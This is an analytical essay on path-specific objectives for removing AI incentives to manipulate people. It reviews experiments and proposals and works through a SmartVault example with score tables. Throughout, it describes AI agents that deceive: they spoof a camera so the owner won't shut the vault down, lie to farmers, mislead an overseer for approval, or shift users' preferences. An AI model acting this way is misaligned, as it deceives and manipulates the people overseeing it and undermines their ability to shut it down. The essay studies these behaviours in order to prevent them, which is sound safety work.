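An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and scores 10. With the state held fixed, the path-specific objective calculates the score as though the person were still on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, even if the agent pushes the person off it, so the agent takes the long way.

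| Plan | Ordinary return | Path-specific return | Return with an 11-point penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty in the last column would also have prevented the barging, and it is easy to specify in this case. Farquhar and colleagues include it only as an independent check on the agent's behaviour, because the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set.

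If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the objective uses the person's current position and the short way is now worth 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 with the penalty. An agent that never took the short way would have had a lower penalised score.

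They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. But after an accident, the agent also has no incentive to pull the person out of the river. Likewise, a system that misled someone by mistake would gain nothing from the effects of correcting that person's beliefs.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. A population of small neural networks learned to predict what each user would click, and every ten steps the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This selection favored networks that brought back predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

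The researchers treated preferences as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty by providing a good service. (One could argue that loyalty to a recommender is itself a delicate matter.) They then changed the score that determined which networks to copy, and tried each way of setting the natural value:

| Method | Natural value of users' preferences |
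|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What they would have become under random recommendations |
| State baseline | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step |
| Fixed state | What they were at the start |

All three methods reduced the change in preferences by the end of training, without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate or affecting the growth of loyalty. The policy baseline worked slightly better than the others, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Krueger's own remedy, which moves the networks to different groups of users at every step, reduced the change in preferences at first because it slowed learning, but increased it in the long run. It made the networks more accurate, and accurate networks showed users more of the same topics.

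Preferences still changed under all three methods. They changed even when the recommendations were random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. A good recommender makes this worse by repeatedly showing people their favourite topics. The system had no incentive to change users' preferences, but it changed them anyway because those preferences were unstable.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they acknowledge that it is much easier to show that something is unstable than to prove it stable. They also note that the objective would do little good if the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, is also the content that would radicalise them. A system that serves the user's current interests would then radicalise them without gaining anything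 from the change.

### Why experiments can't measure the score

Beyond a single time step, no experiment can determine the effects that the objective uses. Suppose today's post affects whether a user returns tomorrow. Returning is part of the robust state. It leads to more clicks, which should count, but it also exposes the user to more posts that change their opinions, an effect that shouldn't count.

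Calculating the score requires knowing how many clicks a user would make if they returned tomorrow but their opinions developed as if they hadn't. Nobody can observe this, because the same user can't both return and stay away. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005 that this problem arises whenever a variable carries part of the action's effect along a permitted path and part along a blocked one.

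In a simulation, the designers can run both possibilities with the same random events and combine the results. This is valid if the simulation satisfies certain assumptions about how its variables would behave in worlds that didn't happen. The designers also know the delicate state in their own simulation, even if the agent can't observe it. With real people, they have to rely on approximations. Farquhar and colleagues accept that these will sometimes be inaccurate, but note that all of theirs still remove the incentive, because none lets the action affect the delicate state.

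### A variable with an accomplice

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the incentive can survive in practice if the delicate state is closely tied to something the objective leaves free. Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. It can match a new player against a skilled opponent with a longsword or an equally skilled one with a flashy, expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but a player who loses to the mace will overrate it and buy one.

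Suppose the designers protect the player's ranking of the weapons. The system should then predict purchases as if the ranking hadn't changed, and so gain nothing by choosing the opponent with the mace. But players who lose to a mace also learn how to use one, and this knowledge isn't protected. The system has seen only two kinds of player:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player buys |
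|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace |

The system now has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned to use the mace but still considered the weapons equal. No such player is in the data. If the system has learned that the ranking determines the purchase, it predicts a longsword, and the objective works. If it has learned that knowledge determines the purchase, it predicts a mace and keeps choosing the opponent with the mace. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, which is the same problem as training a probe for Noor's belief only on stories in which she is right.

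More data may include a few players with the missing combination, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

In the comments, the researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that an agent without a control incentive can still influence a variable as a side effect. They had already renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse, because the agent could learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. This objection seems right, though it is about estimation. The proof assumes that the designers can calculate the return with the ranking at its natural value, but they can't do that from the game's data.

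### Losing helpful influence

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The agent gets two points if the opponent doesn't attack, and one point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent attacks only if the agent retreats.

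A weak agent gets two points for defending, by appearing strong, but only one for retreating, so it learns to deceive. A path-specific objective removes the agent's influence on the opponent's decision. The agent can then gain only by choosing the action that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy.

In the second game, the agent knows a number and sends a signal to a partner, who has to bet on the number. The agent usually scores when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the partner. The agent can score only by influencing the partner, so once the objective removes this influence, every policy scores the same and the agent learns nothing.

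Sahbane and colleagues had better results with *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects it if it fails. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But shielding needs a safe initial policy, and the researchers checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in a very small game.

The difficulty in the second game is serious for any system meant to inform people. The path through a person's beliefs includes the benefit of teaching them as well as the benefit of deceiving them, so a path-specific objective that excludes this path removes both.

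### Newer proposals

*MONA* (2025) uses the path test to analyse an agent that cares only about the reward for its current step and an overseer's approval of that step. The agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. This design removes the incentive for long-term schemes without anyone having to represent a person's beliefs. But the design separates effects by when they happen rather than by what they pass through, so if the agent can win approval by misleading the overseer in a single step, it still has an incentive to do so.

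A 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues, now called *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, adds *impact incentives*, which also cover variables that an agent will predictably change as a side effect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may change someone's preferences, whether or not the system benefits. It measures this change against what the preferences would have been under a baseline policy, and caps both the change in a single step and the total over time. Such limits would apply to the recommender that accidentally made people fond of pandas. But if the baseline were a random recommender, they would still allow any change in preferences that random recommendations cause.

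Both kinds of protection matter for agents whose goal is to preserve people's options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose rewarding an AI for people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They measure one person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is roughly the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, reduced for delay, and the sum covers every goal the person might have. Someone who can choose between eight goals and be sure of achieving any of them has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The agent maximises a combination of everyone's power over time, which gives extra weight to those who have least.

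Heitzig and Potham expect such an agent to communicate well and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, but they recognise that it might give people false beliefs about one another. For example, two farmers might share a well that will run dry if either takes too much. The AI could tell each of them that the other will retaliate against overuse, although neither would. Both would then take less, the well would last, and both would keep more of their options. The lie would raise the AI's score by increasing the farmers' power.

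A path-specific objective could remove this incentive by calculating the farmers' power as if their expectations of each other had followed their natural course. But protecting people's beliefs about the agent in the same way would also remove its incentive to make binding commitments about its own behaviour. Heitzig and Potham show that their agent would make such commitments because people can plan better when they know what it will do, and this benefit depends on what people believe about the agent.

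Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty instead, based on the difference between what people expect of each other and what the AI's model of human behaviour predicts. This would discourage the lie about retaliation and also encourage the AI to share what it knows. The penalty works only for beliefs that can be right or wrong, and it uses the AI's model as the standard. If the AI were wrong about the farmers, it would score higher by persuading them to share its mistake.

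The analysis in both 2026 papers is theoretical, and *MONA* doesn't single out a person's beliefs. The only direct tests of path-specific objectives described here are the barging agent, the simulated recommender and the two small games.

### What the world model must provide

A designer who wants to use a path-specific objective needs several things from a world model:

1. **A separate variable for the delicate state.** The model must be able to change it without also changing whatever usually goes with it. In the weapons game, this means being able to change the player's ranking but not their knowledge.
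2. **Its causes.** The designer has to find every route by which an action reaches the delicate state, including indirect ones. A recommender can change someone's opinions through the posts it shows and also by keeping them on the site for longer. If the designer misses a route, part of the incentive remains.
3. **Its value under an action the agent doesn't take.** A policy baseline requires a forecast of how the person would have developed under the default policy. A fixed state requires only a record of how they were, but it becomes less realistic the more they would have changed anyway.
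4. **Its effects on the score.** The model has to combine the natural value with the consequences of the action the agent is considering, even if the two never occur together.

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, included in *Math for AI safety* (2026), gives some reason to expect capable agents to have much of this information. Suppose an agent still chooses nearly optimal policies after any local change to how its environment works. Then, under fairly general conditions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model is more accurate the closer the choices are to optimal, and exact if they are optimal. If people's opinions affect the score, the model includes those opinions and their causes.

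But the theorem doesn't require the agent to store an opinion in one place, where a designer could find it and replace it with its natural value. It also doesn't apply to an agent that does well only in familiar conditions. The game's recommender does well with the players it has seen, but it may be unable to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use the mace without overrating it.

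## The owner's belief as the protected variable in the SmartVault

A path-specific objective scores an agent using what a person would have believed if the agent had taken a default action. The SmartVault's predictor can already forecast the video that would follow any plan, including one the system never carries out. The human simulator could then predict what the owner would believe after watching that video. Christiano and colleagues don't assign scores to the vault's plans, so the scores in the example below are invented.

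### Three plans

A thief is on the way. Once the diamond is either safe or gone for good, the owner looks at the camera feed and shuts the vault down if she believes the diamond is gone. The system scores 10 points if the vault is still running afterward and 5 points if the diamond is there, minus a penalty for the plan it uses.

| Plan | Chance that the diamond goes | What the camera shows | Cost |
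|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 20% | The truth | 1 |
| Spoof the camera | 60% | A diamond, always | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 50% | The truth | 0 |

Spoofing makes a theft slightly more likely than doing nothing does, because it ties up equipment that would have slowed the thief. The owner believes whatever she sees on the screen.

If the system guards the diamond, there is an 80% chance that the diamond stays and the owner leaves the vault running, so the average score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 11. If it spoofs the camera, the vault always keeps running but the diamond stays only 40% of the time, so the average score is 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 11.5. Doing nothing scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on average. An ordinary agent therefore spoofs the camera, even though it loses the diamond three times as often as it would by guarding it.

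Now let the owner's belief be the delicate state, with doing nothing as the default action. Under the default, she would believe half the time that the diamond had gone. Every plan therefore gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for the vault, whatever the owner would really see. The points for the diamond and the cost still depend on the plan:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Belief at its natural value | The same, with no points for the diamond |
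|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Spoof | 11.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Do nothing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Protecting the belief makes guarding the best plan. (Strictly, the objective combines the two possible worlds case by case, but the points for the vault and the diamond simply add up, so averages are enough here.)

### Measuring the diamond

The last column shows the case where the system gets no points for the diamond itself. An ordinary agent would still have an honest reason to guard it, because an owner who sees her diamond leaves the vault running. Protecting her belief removes both that reason and the reason to spoof, so doing nothing becomes the best plan.

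The objective therefore has to count the diamond directly, which requires a measure that doesn't pass through anyone's belief. This is the direct translator's job. Here are the path-specific scores with three ways of awarding the 5 points:

| Who says whether the diamond is there | Guard | Spoof | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct translator | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| The human simulator, from the chosen plan's video | 8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
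| The owner, with her belief at its natural value | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |

When the human simulator is the judge, spoofing the video again scores highest, even though the owner's belief is protected. The spoofed video always shows a diamond, so the simulator always awards the 5 points. The objective therefore needs both reporters, as did correcting the misleading ratings for the robot hand.

An accurate measure of the real diamond isn't enough by itself to prevent spoofing either. The ordinary scores already count the real diamond, but spoofing still scores highest because the other 10 points depend on what the owner believes.

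But if designers had a direct translator, they could also let the owner ask it about the diamond before she decides whether to shut the vault down. She would then act on the truth, and spoofing would score only 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 5.5, against 11 for guarding. For a plain fact like this one, telling the owner seems better than protecting her belief. Protection would matter more where an honest answer isn't enough. For example, the system might make the owner so fond of it that she keeps it running even when she knows the diamond is gone, or it might change her political views.

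### Where the simulator fits

The human simulator could supply the natural value as follows:

1. The predictor forecasts the video that would follow if the system did nothing.
2. The human simulator receives this video and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?"
3. The designers treat the answer as the owner's natural belief and work out whether she would shut the vault down.
4. For each plan, they combine this result with the direct translator's answer about the diamond and the cost of the plan.

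In a causal model, the human simulator is a good candidate for the rule that determines the owner's belief, because it takes a video and returns a conclusion. The belief to protect is the conclusion it returns for the default plan's video. Designers can get this belief by running the simulator on that video, so they don't have to find it stored in the network.

The forecast for the default plan also stays the same whichever plan the system chooses, as Farquhar and colleagues require of any natural value. Real footage wouldn't meet this requirement, because spoofing changes it.

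The third step is easy here only because one belief determines one decision. A real owner might phone the police, question the guards or offer a reward. To predict these actions, the designers would have to insert the natural belief into the predictor's own model of the owner, and a self-contained simulator doesn't give them a way to do that.

The simulator also gives the conclusion that ARC's idealised labeller would reach, not the owner's. The labeller and the owner should agree more often about the default plan than about the spoofing plan, because the default plan contains no suspicious actions for the labeller to examine. But a thief can still fool one and not the other.

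Suppose that when the system does nothing, the thief leaves a fake diamond after 60% of thefts. The labeller recognises every fake, and the owner recognises none. Her real natural belief would keep the vault running 80% of the time, while the simulator's answer implies 50%. In the original example, this error is harmless because correcting it would add 3 points to every plan and leave their order unchanged.

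The error matters if the value of a running vault depends on the plan. Suppose guarding no longer carries a one-point penalty but wears out the machinery, so that a running vault is worth 8 points afterwards instead of 10. With the labeller's belief, guarding scores 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8 and doing nothing scores 7.5. With the owner's belief, guarding scores 0.8 × 8 + 4 = 10.4 and doing nothing scores 0.8 × 10 + 2.5 = 10.5. Using the labeller's belief by mistake therefore changes the chosen plan from doing nothing to guarding. Spoofing doesn't win in either case, because the system can't influence either belief as the objective calculates it.

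The fake diamond also raises doubt about whether to use the default at all. Christiano and colleagues also compare what a person would conclude in different possible worlds, but they refuse to favour the conclusion the person would reach if the AI did nothing, because somebody else may be manipulating the person. Here the thief is manipulating the owner, but the objective treats the owner's mistake as natural, so the system gains nothing by exposing the fake.

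### Beliefs that don't come apart

Beliefs may be too closely connected to protect one at a time. An owner who sees her diamond on the screen may also conclude that the system works, that her guards are honest and that she has no reason to worry. Any of these beliefs could stop her from shutting the vault down. If the designers protect only her belief about the diamond, the system can still benefit from spoofing because of its effect on her other beliefs.

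Let s be the share of the belief's effect that escapes the protection in this way. The points for the vault are then a mixture of the protected value, 5, and the real one, which is 8 for guarding, 10 for spoofing and 5 for doing nothing. This gives

guard = 8 + 3s,  spoof = 6.5 + 5s,  do nothing = 7.5

Guarding and spoofing are equal when 2s = 1.5, so spoofing wins once s exceeds 0.75. This threshold depends on how many points the diamond is worth. If it were worth 2.5 points instead of 5, spoofing would win once s exceeded 0.25, and if it were worth none, an s of 0.1 would be enough. A good measure of the diamond therefore also makes the protection less fragile.

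One reply is that this belief should be much easier to separate from the owner's other beliefs than a political outlook would be, because it concerns one object at one time. Another is to protect the connected beliefs together. If the human simulator receives the default plan's entire video, it can answer many questions about what the owner would conclude, and its answers should be consistent because they come from the same evidence. Protecting the beliefs together leaves fewer routes for s to measure, but it also removes more of the credit the system would get for useful influence.

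Neither reply addresses combinations that never occur. To score the guarding plan, the designers may need to know what an owner would do if she believed the diamond was gone while it sat in front of her. No data would show this. The mobile game example has the same gap, since no player had learned to use the mace without overrating it.

### Collecting the data

Modeling how beliefs change might seem to require examples of manipulation. To learn how spoofed footage affects people, researchers would have to show it to them. Deceiving people about a diamond would do little harm, but deceiving them about politics or medicine could be harmful.

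The formula U(a, Z(ā)) answers this well because it uses the belief the owner would have under the default plan, never the belief that spoofing would give her. If designers choose a harmless default, they could train the model on harmless footage. They would need data on manipulation only for other purposes, such as estimating s or limiting how far any plan may change a belief.

For some beliefs, researchers can also collect such data and then undo the effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it could shift average belief substantially in both directions. Later corrections reversed the increases in belief. This works for conspiracy theories because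 researchers know which way to correct people, whereas political values have no agreed correction.

### When the owner also sets the goal

So far, the owner can only shut the vault down. A system that learns its goals from her has more reasons to influence what she believes. Farquhar and colleagues show that several remedies for *reward tampering*, where an agent interferes with the process that issues its reward, are special cases of their method. But protecting that process isn't enough if the agent can change the mind of the person who instructs it.

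Suppose the vault repels thieves with a gas that makes the neighbours ill. The owner doesn't know this, and would forbid the gas if she found out. What the system gains from her ignorance depends on how it treats a change of goal:

| How the system is built | Its incentive |
|---|---|
| It judges the future by its present goal, but expects to follow a new goal if she sets one | To keep her from learning about the gas |
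| It judges the future by its present goal, and plans as if that goal will never change | None, but its plans may fail when the goal changes |
| It tries to satisfy whatever she wants at the time | To persuade her to want something easier |

In the first and third designs, the system's action can affect its score through the owner's beliefs. Calculating the score with her beliefs at their natural value would remove either design's incentive to manipulate them.

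Two other remedies don't require a model of the owner's beliefs. Developers could use her ratings to train only the system's successor, so that the system which influenced her never benefits from her changed opinion. The drawback is that she and the system can't adjust to each other during a task. Alternatively, a second model could summarise how a message is meant to change her mind, and she could read the summary before deciding whether to read the message. This assumes that the summary is less persuasive than the argument it describes, which seems plausible but could fail against a very capable system.

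### Protecting the decision instead

Designers might avoid the problem of representing beliefs by protecting what the owner does. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues took a similar approach to deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane and colleagues restate their definition, an agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person falsely believes the claim, and the agent doesn't believe it.

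On this definition, both belief and intention depend on behaviour. The owner believes the diamond is there if she acts as though she had observed it, and would have acted differently if she had observed that it was gone. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a plan, so that it would be willing to choose a different plan if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

The spoofing plan meets all three conditions whenever the diamond is stolen:

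- The system intends the owner to leave the vault running. If this were guaranteed, guarding would score 13, doing nothing 12.5 and spoofing 11.5, so the system would no longer spoof.
- The owner falsely believes that the diamond is there. She leaves the vault running, and would have shut it down if she had seen the empty pedestal.
- The system doesn't believe that the diamond is there. If it had known that the diamond would stay, it could have saved the cost of spoofing.

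This test has the advantage of not requiring a probe, but it counts a belief only if the belief affects the owner's decision. If she had already promised to keep the vault running until Friday, she would have no belief about the diamond by this test, however badly the system had misled her.

The objective that Sahbane and colleagues tested corresponds here to holding fixed how often the owner shuts the vault down. The scores are again 8, 6.5 and 7.5, because her decision depends only on her belief about the diamond.

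The two methods differ when she has other reasons to shut the vault down. Suppose guarding uses so much electricity that she shuts the vault down a fifth of the time because of the bill, whatever she believes about the diamond. If the objective protects only her belief, guarding scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 4 − 1 = 7, and the system does nothing. If it protects her decision, guarding still scores 8, and the system ignores the bill. A belief variable is harder to obtain, but it lets the system respond to her legitimate objections.

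A false picture on the screen also doesn't prove that the system had a motive to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but the benefit of misleading someone has no effect on what it does. To test whether a model does respond to that benefit, Shkolnikov suggests checking whether it prefers a falsehood only when the falsehood brings an advantage.

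Designers could run a similar check on the vault by testing it in a setting where the shutdown no longer depends on the picture. An ordinary agent should stop spoofing there. If a system with a path-specific objective spoofs equally often in both settings, the spoofing is probably a side effect or an error. In experiments with two families of open-weight language models, Shkolnikov found that changing what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer, so the kind of response this check is meant to detect occurs in real models.

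### No reason to inform

Protecting the owner's belief also removes the system's reason to inform her, which was the problem in Sahbane and colleagues' betting game. Suppose the diamond is safe but the camera has failed. The owner sees a blank screen, assumes the worst and is about to shut the vault down. For 1 point, the system can repair the camera and let her see the truth:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific, if the default is to leave the camera | Path-specific, if the default is to repair it |
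|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the camera broken | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Repair the camera | 14 | 4 | 14 |

An ordinary agent repairs the camera, but an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't, because it gets no credit for correcting the owner's belief. Changing the default to an honest one doesn't help. The objective then calculates the score as though she had already seen the diamond, whether or not the agent repairs the camera, so the agent skips the repair because it would only lose a point by making it.

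Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to get around that scrutiny. A path-specific objective treats both alike, since both act through belief.

Designers could reward useful information directly. If a working camera were worth 2 points in itself, repairing it would score 6 and leaving it broken would score 5. They would then have to decide what the owner ought to know, which is easy for a camera and much harder for politics. They could also have a separate reporter inform her. The part of the system that chooses plans would have no reason to repair the camera, but she could ask the reporter about the diamond.

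Designers could instead restrict what the system may say and leave its incentives alone. When Costello and colleagues told their model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This restriction preserves the incentive to teach, but also the incentive to mislead with carefully chosen facts, and designers can enforce it only where they can check accuracy. In the SmartVault, checking accuracy again requires the direct translator.

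### How stable are people's beliefs?

A system with no incentive to deceive the owner could still mislead her by accident if her belief isn't stable. Suppose a second way to guard the diamond is just as effective and subtracts 0.5 from the score instead of 1, but the equipment happens to freeze the camera on an old picture of the diamond. Its path-specific score is 5 + 4 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is higher than the score for careful guarding. The system doesn't gain from deceiving the owner, but it deceives her in every case where the thief succeeds. Carey and colleagues would call this an impact incentive.

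Most of the evidence about real beliefs concerns deliberate influence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments with 6,923 people. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

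Everyday use looks quite different. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot the researchers had built. Everyone used an ordinary version for the first four weeks. For the next eight, one group used a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation, while the rest kept the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

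The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the difference comes from lack of opportunity, so it doesn't necessarily show that people's political opinions are very stable. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across it. For people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. The argument was usually brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but didn't change their minds any more than the others.

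The experiment gives some indirect reassurance about the case that matters for stability, a chatbot with no aim at all. If a chatbot that tries to change an opinion barely succeeds in ordinary use, one that isn't trying may well change it even less. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments subtle, so a system that isn't trying to persuade could still have a larger effect if it brought up a subject more often. A chatbot that favours whatever users find most interesting might do this without aiming to influence their opinions.

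The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether eight weeks with the ordinary version changed anybody's views. A direct test of stability would compare people who use an ordinary chatbot with similar people who use none, and would measure many beliefs, since nobody would know in advance which ones might change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the strong effects in persuasion studies have appeared in the wider world, but a gradual, unintended change would be hard to notice there.

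Christiano and colleagues describe how people might slowly lose their judgement without anyone having planned it. The air they live in might differ slightly from the air they are adapted to, and they might feel fine at first. An observer might not see that anything was wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping people in familiar conditions where possible and making changes slowly. A path-specific objective gives a system no reason to do either.

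Some beliefs are also more stable than others. A voter's opinion of basic income draws on years of experience, conversation and news, so a few sentences from a chatbot are a small influence by comparison. The owner's belief about the diamond depends on one camera, so a single frozen picture is enough to mislead the owner.
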